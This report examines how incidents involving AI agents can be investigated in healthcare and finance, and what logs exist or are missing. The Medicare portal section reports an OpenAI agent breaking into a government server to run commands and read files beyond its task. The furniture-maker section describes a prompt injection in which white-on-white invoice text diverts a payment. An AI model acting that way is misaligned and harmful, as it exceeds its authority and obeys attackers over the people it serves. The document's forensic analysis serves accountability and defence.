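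| Somebody else, or the agent itself, approved the order in Dr Hale's session | The approval event, with the session, the workstation and the method of login |

Suppose the hospital has the agent's log, and the laboratory query returned a result from three weeks earlier, when the patient's kidneys were working normally. The agent's draft may have been a reasonable response to outdated information. Suppose also that the saved screen reads "kidney function: normal" and gives no date. Dr Hale could have caught the error only by opening the results herself, and the ordinary access log shows whether she did. The hospital should repair the laboratory connection and add the date to the screen rather than send Dr Hale on a prescribing course, which would achieve very little.

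If the log shows that the agent received the new result, the officer can rule out the old result as the cause. This is more worrying, because the agent raised the dose despite having the correct information and may have done the same to other patients with failing kidneys. She should search its log for them before finishing this case.

Several explanations can also be true at once. The account above requires both an old result and an unhelpful screen, and Dr Hale may have been hurrying as well. The approval times could show that she signed 30 drafts in two minutes, which would be good evidence of haste but wouldn't prove that she failed to read this one. The officer would still have to ask why the hospital gave one doctor 30 drafts to check before her ward round.

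Without the agent's log, the officer cannot tell which of these explanations is correct. She may not even know that the agent was involved, in which case there is a seventh explanation, that Dr Hale simply ordered the wrong dose. The chart makes this the easiest explanation to accept and contains nothing that contradicts it. The incomplete record is biased as well as uninformative, because it names the doctor who approved the order but omits the software that wrote it.

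### What reports to the regulator leave out

If the officer concludes that the agent contributed to the harm, the hospital may have to notify a regulator. Under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, hospitals must report within ten working days any death or serious injury that a medical device may have caused. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they recurred. They usually have 30 days, or five when they must act quickly to prevent substantial harm to the public.

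These duties apply only to medical devices. Gerke and Simon think that scribes are unlikely to count as devices if they only transcribe. An agent that drafts doses is more likely to count, but US law exempts some software that supports a clinician's decision, provided the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendation. The hospital may not know whether its agent is exempt, and if it is, nobody has to report the digoxin incident to the FDA.

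Reports about devices go into a public database called MAUDE. The AI products in it analyse scans, identify microbes, monitor heart rhythms or measure blood sugar. The studies below show what happens to the evidence when hospitals and manufacturers report AI failures through a system designed for equipment such as stents and hip implants. They can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, because the AI products in MAUDE are not agents.

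Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, drawn from a dataset of 823 AI devices. They compared the information missing from these reports with the information missing from reports on medical devices generally.

| Field | Missing, AI devices | Missing, medical devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
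| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The reported counts for the second row, 610 of 943, work out at 65%, not 73%, but that is still well above 43%. A better reason for caution is that two products account for 594 of the 943 reports: a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor sold directly to consumers. The gaps may therefore depend heavily on how two companies fill in a form. In some of the glucose monitor reports, the company had tried to get more information, but the customer refused to help or never replied.

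Reports can also put an event in the wrong category. Only two of the 943 record a death. Both patients used the glucose monitor, and neither death was attributed to the device in the report's narrative. One injury report concerned a heart scan that wrongly appeared normal. The manufacturer, HeartFlow, traced the error to one of its human analysts, not its software. Babic and colleagues suggest that reporters choose categories by what happened to the patient, whatever the cause. An officer who reported the digoxin case as "injury" would be doing the same, and nobody searching the database could tell from that category whether the agent, the ordering software or Dr Hale was at fault.

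Most AI devices have no adverse event reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events for 691 devices, but they involved only 36 of the devices. This could mean that the other 655 are safe, that few hospitals use them, or that nobody recognised their errors. Recall data give some reason to doubt that they are safe. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices and matched them to MAUDE reports and safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 43 devices, and for 22 of those the researchers found neither a report nor a notice. They matched records by product and company name, so they may have missed some.

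Ren and colleagues also looked at the codes that describe each problem. Manufacturers had recalled nine of the 18 devices with the code for "insufficient information", compared with 3.8% of the other devices. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated that devices with this code had about three times the risk of recall, but plausible values ranged from a slightly lower risk to almost 13 times the risk. The estimate is too uncertain to show that poor information predicts recalls, but the findings are enough to show that a report with insufficient information should not reassure anyone.

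Even a large number of reports may not identify a cause. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. One product, the TruDi Navigation System, shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the product's maker added AI, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since.

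The increase is striking, but the reports do not show how often surgeons used the system before and after the change, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one event. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. Two patients who had strokes are suing. A court's protective order covers material that might help settle whether the AI contributed to any injury, and Reuters could not see it.

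Sometimes only the manufacturer can check whether a device failed. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found that the device had missed an event in only one. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data, but declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case. The company may be right, but a hospital that filed one of those reports would have to rely on the company's account.

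Outsiders also have trouble finding the relevant reports. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes a search of several countries' databases in which researchers had to screen records by hand, because the standard names for medical devices include no codes for AI.

The FDA has also tried to improve monitoring through non-binding guidance. Draft guidance from January 2025 encourages manufacturers of AI-enabled devices to plan how they will track the devices' performance once hospitals are using them. Final guidance from December 2024 lets manufacturers agree certain updates with the FDA in advance. A device's model can then change without a new application, which makes the version number more important to an investigator.

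Performance monitoring and case investigation need different records. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. That result alone does not show a malfunction, since one in five patients given this prediction should be healthy. If the device gives the same prediction to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is clearly wrong, but no single report would reveal this. The digoxin agent could present the opposite problem, since the officer would need the log of the run on the morning in question even if the agent's average performance were excellent.

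### What the patient can find out

The hospital also has to tell the patient. English law requires it to do so promptly, with an explanation and an apology, while the rules in the United States vary by state. The officer can tell him that he received too much digoxin, but she can explain why only if the hospital has the entries she needed for her own analysis. If he asks for a copy of his health record, it will include the line that names Dr Hale.

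An August 2026 ruling suggests that patients may struggle to get the recordings that AI scribes make of their appointments. Henry's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* describes the case, *Raphael v. Mantei*. At the end of a video appointment, a doctor at the Vancouver Clinic in Washington state told Gail Raphael that she would no longer treat her. The clinic's scribe had recorded the appointment, and Raphael asked for the audio. State law gives patients access to their health information, except material that a provider compiles and uses solely for purposes such as administration. The judge found that the clinic used the recording for an administrative purpose, helping doctors write their notes, and that Raphael therefore had no right to it under that law.

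The American Medical Association, which published Henry's article, had filed a brief arguing for this result. The association compared the recordings to dictation and handwritten notes, which doctors have long discarded, and argued that only the final note contains the doctor's professional judgement. The comparison is reasonable when the note is accurate, but when patient and doctor disagree about what was said, the recording is the only account that neither of them wrote.

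The decision comes from one trial court and concerns a patient's right of access, so it leaves open whether a court could order a clinic to produce such a recording in a malpractice case. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* treats the status of recordings in complaints and lawsuits as unsettled and calls for clearer policies on what counts as the official record. A hospital might use the court's reasoning to argue that an agent's log is administrative too. That argument would be weaker for the digoxin draft because it proposed a treatment rather than only documenting one.

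Lawyers who advise hospitals draw a similar line. In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, Flynn asks whether the AI's output materially informed or documented a clinical decision. The digoxin draft clearly did. Shah would put content that a clinician has reviewed in the health record, leave drafts to a retention policy and keep system logs in separate technical files. This would keep the chart readable and serve an investigation adequately if the technical files were kept as long as the chart. Both men's advice is partly about avoiding litigation, though, and Flynn warns that keeping too much also creates legal exposure.

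### The Medicare portal

In the digoxin case, the hospital chose the agent and could have decided what to log. A health organisation can also be harmed by an agent it has never heard of. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent treated no patients, and neither organisation has reported harm to any. The case is relevant here because the two organisations held different parts of the evidence, and one of them did not know for 12 weeks that it needed to investigate.

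The main account comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them into a timeline. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. It broke in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian time (June 18 in the United States).

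OpenAI found the breach in its own records after the Hugging Face attack, when it reviewed what it described as billions of test and training runs. Its security team had documented the breach by August 12. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address where the public can report security flaws. The agency's staff first saw the message when they checked that inbox the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later.

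According to the email, the model had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access. The company offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

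Services Australia had to check OpenAI's account against its own systems. On September 15 its staff, with help from specialists who test systems by attacking them, confirmed that the flaw was real, and they took the portal offline that evening. Confirming the flaw proved that an intruder could have done what OpenAI described, but not that the agent had done nothing more. To check that, the agency needed its server logs, which its staff were still reviewing on September 18.

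On the same day, an official sent the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, a submission that rated the incident "low impact". It said there was currently no evidence that anyone had accessed, altered or deleted patient records, personal information, credentials or data. The wording closely follows OpenAI's email, but a reader could easily have mistaken it for a finding by the agency, which had not yet finished checking.

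Accounts also differ on what the agent obtained. OpenAI's email refers to program files and settings, and Information Age refers to public and non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) says the model accessed non-public Medicare statistics. All three could be correct if the files contained unpublished figures, but losing a program's settings is different from losing health statistics. Investigators could resolve this by listing the files and checking the list against both OpenAI's transcript of the run and the server's log.

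The prime minister's office, the country's AI Safety Institute and its cyber security coordinator did not learn of the breach until September 19, nine days after the email. Staff in Gallagher's office had meanwhile worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first. Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of cyber security, said in a text message that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about it without mutual consent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breaches public later that month.

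At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports him saying that the company delayed contacting anyone because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had learned that it should tell people even when its information is incomplete. He also agreed that, without OpenAI's email, the breach might never have come to light. If so, Services Australia's monitoring had not detected the intrusion in the 12 weeks before the email, although Kwon described the method as "not super-sophisticated".

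Evidence could have been lost because of the delay. An organisation that kept its server logs for 60 days would have lost the entries for June 19 in the middle of August, a few days after OpenAI documented the breach and more than three weeks before OpenAI sent the email. The organisation could not then have checked OpenAI's account of what happened. OpenAI's reason for waiting was that it wanted more facts, but some of those facts were in the other party's logs.

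By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Its review of earlier runs goes back to November 2025, covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. Kwon said the company had found no other Australian cases so far. The government was still doing its own review of the Medicare breach, including whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. It was also considering a requirement to report AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. Such a rule would help a hospital or health agency most if the deadline ran from when the developer first discovered the breach, because the hospital's or agency's own logs are more likely to still exist then.

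## Investigating losses and errors in finance

Banks and brokers record each transaction in detail because the parties may later disagree about it. An investigator looking into a wrong payment can usually find the amount, the time, both accounts, and the login or key that authorised it. She can ask a person why they made the payment, but if an AI agent made it, she also needs to know what instructions the agent had and what it read, which ordinary financial records don't include.

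### What a transaction record contains

A payment leaves several matching records. The payer's bank stores the order with its account numbers, amount, date and a short reference, and its access log shows the credentials and network address used. The payee's bank records the money arriving, and the payer's accounting software links the payment to an invoice. Because separate organisations hold these records, an investigator can check one against another. In the digoxin case, only the hospital and its suppliers ever had the drafts, so nobody else could have confirmed their contents.

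A broker's record of an order identifies the customer's account, the security, the quantity, any price limit, the times, and the market where the trade took place.

None of these records has a place for an agent's instructions, the data it read or the alternatives it rejected. Imagine that an investment firm's agent sells a bond at 97 when another dealer was offering 98. The client may have told the agent to sell by noon at any price, in which case the trade was proper. A faulty data connection may have kept the better offer from reaching the agent. Or the agent may have rejected the offer because that dealer was slow to settle, a judgement the firm might not accept. The trading record would read "sold at 97" in all three cases. When a human makes the trade, recorded phone calls and chat messages often supply the missing information.

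The nearest equivalent for an agent is its trace. A full trace would show the client's instruction and the rival offer, but it might not explain the agent's choice. In A-Team Insight's *The Missing Audit Trail in Agentic Workflows*, Yiannis Antoniou, who runs the consultancy Lydatum, says "we don't really have a universal way of saying why they did it". He doubts that a heavily regulated bank could prove in court today that everything its agent did was fully explainable. Lydatum sells help with installing such systems, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but the poor results of automated failure attribution support his view.

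Some firms use a second model to score whether an agent's output matched its task. The score may help catch errors, but it is only an estimate.

### The flash crash of May 2010

Even complete records of individual transactions can be hard to use when an event involves many firms and markets. On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day. Automated trading programs took part, though no AI agents did.

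A trader who wanted to protect an investment in shares started the selling that set off the crash. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would offer 900 in the next. If other programs then bought and resold the same contracts until the volume reached 50,000, it would offer 4,500, even though there were no more real buyers than before.

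Bart Chilton was then a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) valued the sale at over $4 billion and described how traders who profit from price differences spread the shock to other markets within minutes. He insisted there was "no one culprit", since buyers were already scarce and bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets.

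Investigators had to combine records from every exchange to establish even this much. The CFTC worked with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share and options markets. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reports that the SEC analysed data on more than 19 billion shares traded that day, and the best quotes on each exchange in each millisecond for over 7,800 securities. The two regulators published preliminary findings on May 18 and final ones on September 30 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010), 147 days after an event that had lasted minutes.

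Fragmented records were only part of the reason, because the investigators also had to analyse the data and work out causes. Their joint report did not identify Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London. In 2015 US authorities charged him with manipulating the E-mini market that day by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. Economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

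### How the Consolidated Audit Trail followed

The SEC had collected trading data for decades through separate systems. Its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the history. Brokers once answered questions about trades on blue paper forms, and electronic "blue sheets" replaced these in the late 1980s. A separate audit trail for Nasdaq shares followed a settlement in 1996, and one for options followed another settlement in 2000. Regulators could combine these sources, but the work was slow and prone to error, and some databases lacked the shared identifier needed to join them reliably. OpenAI and Hugging Face faced a smaller version of this problem in July 2026.

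Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single system for following every order across every market. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan for the system in 2016. The exchanges reported that the CAT was fully in place in July 2024, more than 14 years after the crash.

The CAT links the order numbers that different firms give the same order. A customer's order might go from one broker to a second and then to an exchange, and each reports what it did under its own order number. A central database matches these numbers in what the SEC calls a "daisy chain" and gives the whole sequence one identifier. A regulator can then start from a completed trade, follow the order back to the broker that first received it, and see any changes or cancellations.

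The system covers shares, including those that trade outside the exchanges, and exchange-listed options. It does not cover futures, so the sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts would not appear in it today. The flash crash would be easier to reconstruct now, but regulators would still have to join its records with separate futures records at the point where the trouble began.

The CAT also no longer identifies customers by name. In 2020 the SEC allowed the exchanges to stop collecting social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers for individuals. In February 2025 it extended this to the names, addresses and years of birth of people in the United States, and in January 2026 it allowed the exchanges to delete such details from the older data. To find out which customer placed an order, a regulator must now ask the broker, often through the electronic blue sheets that the CAT was supposed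 to improve on.

This has reduced the privacy risk but not ended the dispute. In *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns*, SEC Commissioner Peirce (2026), speaking for herself, calls the system "expensive, contentious, and perilous to privacy". She wants a broader rethink of financial surveillance. The case for the CAT is that no other source gives regulators order-level data across markets. Removing the names addresses part of Peirce's objection but makes the system less useful for finding a manipulator like Sarao.

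The cost has been harder to control. In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year. The first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, and after several savings the 2026 budget is about $156 million, still nearly three times the estimate. One reason is that the 2016 plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. At that volume, the 2026 budget is about a dollar per million events, so the system is expensive mainly because regulators want to keep everything.

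Exchanges and brokers have also fought over who should pay for the CAT. A federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding order in July 2025, according to Mondaq's *The CAT’s Ninth Life*. The SEC issued a new order in March 2026, and market participants challenged the funding again the same month. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, argues in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that the SEC should run the CAT directly and pay for it from its own budget, which would save SIFMA's members money. The SEC is considering the idea, but any change is unlikely before late 2027, according to Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail*.

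The CAT starts too late for an investigation of an AI agent. Its chain begins when a broker receives or creates an order, after the agent has decided what to buy or sell. To connect the two records, the firm would have to attach the CAT's order number to the agent's trace before anything went wrong.

### A disputed payment

A furniture maker uses a treasury agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, looks up each supplier's bank details and sends payment requests to the company's bank, using a digital key that the bank issued. At 15:50 on a Friday the finance manager, Priya Nair, types "Pay Brandt's April invoice today". At 16:12 the bank sends £38,400 to an account ending in 7731. The following Wednesday Brandt, a timber supplier whose account ends in 2046, asks why it has not been paid.

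The company tells the bank that it never authorised the payment. The bank correctly replies that the request came with the company's key, but there are four possible explanations for that.

Nair may have given the agent the wrong account herself, for instance after a fraudster phoned her and claimed to be from Brandt. In that case, the agent carried out a valid instruction. Alternatively, the agent may have misread her request and paid the wrong firm, if the company also buys from a toolmaker called Brandt. The invoice may also have contained a hidden instruction to use account 7731. This would be prompt injection, the kind of attack used against Copilot in EchoLeak. Or a thief may have copied the key and sent the request to the bank without involving the agent.

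The bank's payment record would be the same in every case. The following records would separate them.

| Explanation | Nair's messages | What the agent read | Agent's tool call | Bank's access log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid instruction | Name account 7731 | Nothing that conflicts with her instruction | Pays 7731 | Company's server |
| Misread instruction | Name only "Brandt" | Two suppliers called Brandt, each with its own account | Pays 7731, the toolmaker | Company's server |
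| Manipulated agent | Name only "Brandt" | Hidden text giving account 7731 | Pays 7731 | Company's server |
| Stolen credential | Do not mention 7731 | Nothing about 7731 | No matching call | Probably an unfamiliar address |

The company's investigator should first check whether the agent sent the payment. If the agent's software gave each request a number and the bank stored it, she can search the agent's log for the payment's number. A match shows that the request passed through that software. A missing number suggests a stolen key, but only if she has reason to think the agent's log is complete. The network address the bank recorded for the request is a useful second check, although a thief who had broken into the company's server could send requests from the company's own address.

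If the numbers match, she next compares the tool call with Nair's messages. Nair never mentioned an account number in them, so she can rule out the explanation that Nair gave a valid instruction, unless Nair gave the agent the number earlier and the agent stored it in its memory. To choose between the remaining two explanations, she needs the text that the scaffold extracted from the invoice PDF and passed to the model. She may see nothing wrong if she only opens the PDF, because an attacker can hide text by making it white on a white page.

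Suppose she finds the sentence "Brandt's bank details have changed" and the number 7731 in that text, but nowhere on the visible page. This is strong evidence of manipulation. She can strengthen it by replaying the run several times with the sentence and several times without it. If the agent usually sends the money to 7731 with the sentence and to 2046 without it, the hidden text very probably caused the payment.

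The company needs a different fix for each possible cause. To protect Nair from a fraudulent caller, it could require her to call suppliers back on a known number. Unique supplier codes would help prevent a misreading. If someone manipulated the agent through an invoice, the company should stop the agent from taking bank details from invoices. If someone stole the key, the company needs to replace it. An investigator with only the bank's record might replace the key and leave the agent open to manipulation through another invoice. Who bears the £38,400 loss depends on the contracts and the law, and may also depend on the cause.

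Payment companies have started to create some of these records, mainly for shopping agents. Google published its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with the backing of more than 60 companies. It relies on "mandates", which are cryptographically signed digital documents. A buyer who is present signs the exact basket and price, while one who will be away signs conditions in advance, such as a price limit and a deadline. Another mandate shows the card network or the bank that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published a month later, deals with identity by having the agent sign its messages to a shop's website, so that the shop can distinguish it from an unknown bot.

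A signed basket is good evidence that the buyer approved a particular purchase, but conditions signed in advance are easier to dispute. If a buyer signs "running shoes, under £120, by Friday" and the agent orders trail shoes for £115, the purchase meets the price and the deadline but perhaps not the description. The mandate cannot show whether the agent misunderstood "running shoes" or obeyed hidden text on a seller's page, so the investigator would still need the pages that the agent read. A signature proves only that somebody used the buyer's signing key, so a thief who controls the buyer's phone could produce a valid one.

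### What financial regulators ask for

In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) has a new section on generative AI that includes a page on agents. It warns that an agent may act without human approval or beyond the authority its user intended, and that complicated multi-step reasoning can make an outcome "difficult to trace or explain", which makes auditing harder.

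FINRA suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, how to monitor the systems and data agents can reach, and where a person should review their work. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing prompts and outputs and recording which version of a model the firm used and when. If the furniture maker had stored its prompts and they had included the invoice text, its investigator could have found the hidden sentence.

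FINRA presents these as suggestions, with phrases such as "may wish to consider", and does not specify which fields a log should contain or how long firms should keep it. Its existing rules on supervision and record-keeping apply to AI as they do to any other technology. *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI*, the law firm Snell & Wilmer's reading of the document, tells firms that they must log, supervise and be able to reverse the actions of any AI system that responds to a security threat. That is sensible advice, but it goes further than FINRA's text.

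Following one of FINRA's recommendations could destroy evidence. To protect customers' data, FINRA advises firms to have procedures for returning or destroying that data when a contract with an outside supplier ends. If a bank changes suppliers because an agent made costly mistakes, the old supplier might delete the logs of those mistakes, so the bank should copy them first.

FINRA also found that brokerage firms use generative AI most often to summarise documents and extract information from them. This may partly explain why FINRA has not yet set detailed rules for agents that move money.

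Supervisors elsewhere have also relied largely on general rules. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra regulations for AI. It relies on existing rules, including a regime that makes named senior managers responsible for parts of a firm's business. Investigators can use that regime to identify the executive responsible for an agent, but they need other evidence to establish what the agent did.

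The European Union has a more specific rule for trading, which since 2018 has required investment firms to identify, in their trade reports to regulators, the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. A report could therefore show that an agent chose the trade, which is more than the digoxin patient's chart would show, but it would not include the agent's instructions or the data it read. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that explicitly cover AI agents and would have financial firms keep an inventory of the AI they use. An inventory would at least let an investigator find out that an agent existed.

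### The Post Office Horizon case

Regulators and courts have dealt with unreliable financial software before. The worst British example was Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that did not use AI. The Post Office began installing it in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as independent businesses, had to compare the cash in the till with the amount Horizon calculated. If Horizon recorded a £1,000 deposit twice, for example, the branch would appear £1,000 short, and the Post Office would expect the subpostmaster to make up the difference.

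Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's accounts from their own offices. The Post Office denied this for years, but in December 2019 the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that Fujitsu could add transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the original version of Horizon, some of these could look as if somebody in the branch had entered them. Fujitsu logged the use of its most powerful accounts, but for years the log recorded only when staff signed on and off, not what they did in between. A subpostmaster who suspected that somebody else had altered her accounts therefore had little chance of proving it, and the ordinary record named only her, as it named only Dr Hale in the digoxin case.

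Courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon evidence, according to Mayer Brown (2025). In the previous 11 years there had been only 90 convictions for these offences. The rise from about eight a year to more than 50 should have made prosecutors suspect the software, but each court saw only one branch's accounts.

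Post Office bosses should also have known that Horizon was faulty, according to the public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). The Post Office kept defending the system long after that point. It spent more than £100 million of public money fighting subpostmasters who were trying to prove the system was faulty, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them, as The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports.

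Parliament quashed the convictions as a group in May 2024, but officials then had to identify the people affected. By October 2025 the Ministry of Justice had assessed 1,002 cases, identified 611 people with quashed convictions and written to 574, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026). These totals are hard to compare with the 900 because the ministry was still checking which cases met the Act's conditions.

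Reconstructing events afterwards has been slow and expensive. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry began in September 2020, held 226 days of hearings, heard 298 witnesses and reviewed more than 270,000 documents, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*. The first volume, published in July 2025, covers the human impact and compensation. The rest was still unfinished a year later, according to Williams's (2026) *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*. By the end of September 2026, the government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

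The loss of trust has spread to software that came before Horizon. Some branches used the Capture system between 1992 and 2000. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that a 2024 review by the consultancy Kroll found Capture was also likely to be faulty. In October 2026 the government announced an independent investigation into pre-Horizon software. The Post Office has contested appeals against convictions based on Capture and another early system, saying it must follow the courts' rules. Christopher Hodges, who chairs the board that advises on compensation, wrote that this gives "entirely the wrong impression to the public", according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals*.

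The public was angry because Horizon was faulty, its logs were inadequate, and the Post Office denied both problems while prosecuting the people who reported them. Anger is not a measure of trust, however, and the case cannot show how much damage the missing records would have done if the Post Office had admitted early that it did not know why the money was missing.

### The presumption that computers work

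Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a request for views from the Ministry of Justice, explains the history. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor relying on a computer's output had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing this section without a replacement. The repeal took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was installing Horizon in its branches, and the courts then applied the presumption instead.

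A defendant can rebut the presumption that the software was working by showing that it may have been faulty. The prosecution must then prove that it was working. But a defendant will struggle to show a possible fault when the other side holds the error reports and access logs and employs the technical staff. A subpostmaster could say that her figures were wrong, but she could not inspect Fujitsu's records to find out why.

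The presumption's own contribution to the convictions is less clear. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, to its author's knowledge, nobody quoted the presumption in a case involving a subpostmaster. The presumption may have had an indirect effect if lawyers and judges assumed that Horizon worked. In that case, changing it would help future defendants only if prosecutors also had to disclose what they knew about the software's faults.

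Critics want the government to act anyway. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the presumption rested on mistaken conclusions by the Law Commission and calls for urgent reform. It gives the example of court staff who covered up a software bug that caused evidence to disappear or be overwritten.

The counterargument is that software now produces evidence in a huge number of criminal cases, including routine driving offences, and prosecutors could not call an expert to vouch for every device. The ministry therefore proposes to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of an AI system. This would exclude breathalyser readings, as well as evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as emails, photographs and text messages.

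An AI agent's log would not fall entirely into either category. In the furniture maker's case, Nair's message is a communication the software recorded, while an agent's summary of it is text the software generated. The tool call is harder to classify because the model generated its contents and the scaffold recorded them. A court might have to apply different rules to entries in the same file.

The ministry stopped taking responses on April 15, 2025. In September 2026 it was still promising to publish a summary of them "in due course", and the presumption remained in place.

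## Legal duties to keep records, and who bears the loss without them

Some laws require companies to keep records before anything goes wrong, while others govern what a court does when a record is missing. The European Union has both kinds for AI, but its logging duties will not start until December 2027 and will not cover many of the agents that hospitals and banks use. Where no special rule applies, a person harmed by an agent generally has to prove what went wrong, and usually bears the loss if nobody can.

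### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and events that the provider (the Act's term for the developer) and the deployer need to monitor it.

The Act sets minimum log fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as face recognition systems. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for a hospital's dosing agent, whose log must provide a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", so the developer decides, at least at first, whether to record who approved a dose.

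*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting attacks against agents that draws on 23 experts, points out that the Act does not prescribe fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or delegation. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even a log of every input, output and tool call would not be enough, because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do what. In the digoxin case, such a log would show the agent's draft and Dr Hale's approval, but not whether she knew that nobody else was checking the dose. The paper describes the problem well, but Article 12 covers events in the system, and a court might not read it as requiring a record of how people divided the work.

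Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law requires longer. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. The digoxin overdose came to light within days and the Medicare breach after 12 weeks, so six months would have been enough for both. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may not be enough when an attacker corrupts an agent gradually, because the earliest entries could expire before anyone notices.

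The EU postponed these duties in 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. They now begin on December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. Many agents fall into neither group.

| Agent | Probably high-risk? | Logging duty begins |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts drug doses | Yes, if it is a medical device that needs outside approval | August 2, 2028 |
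| Ranks emergency patients by urgency | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
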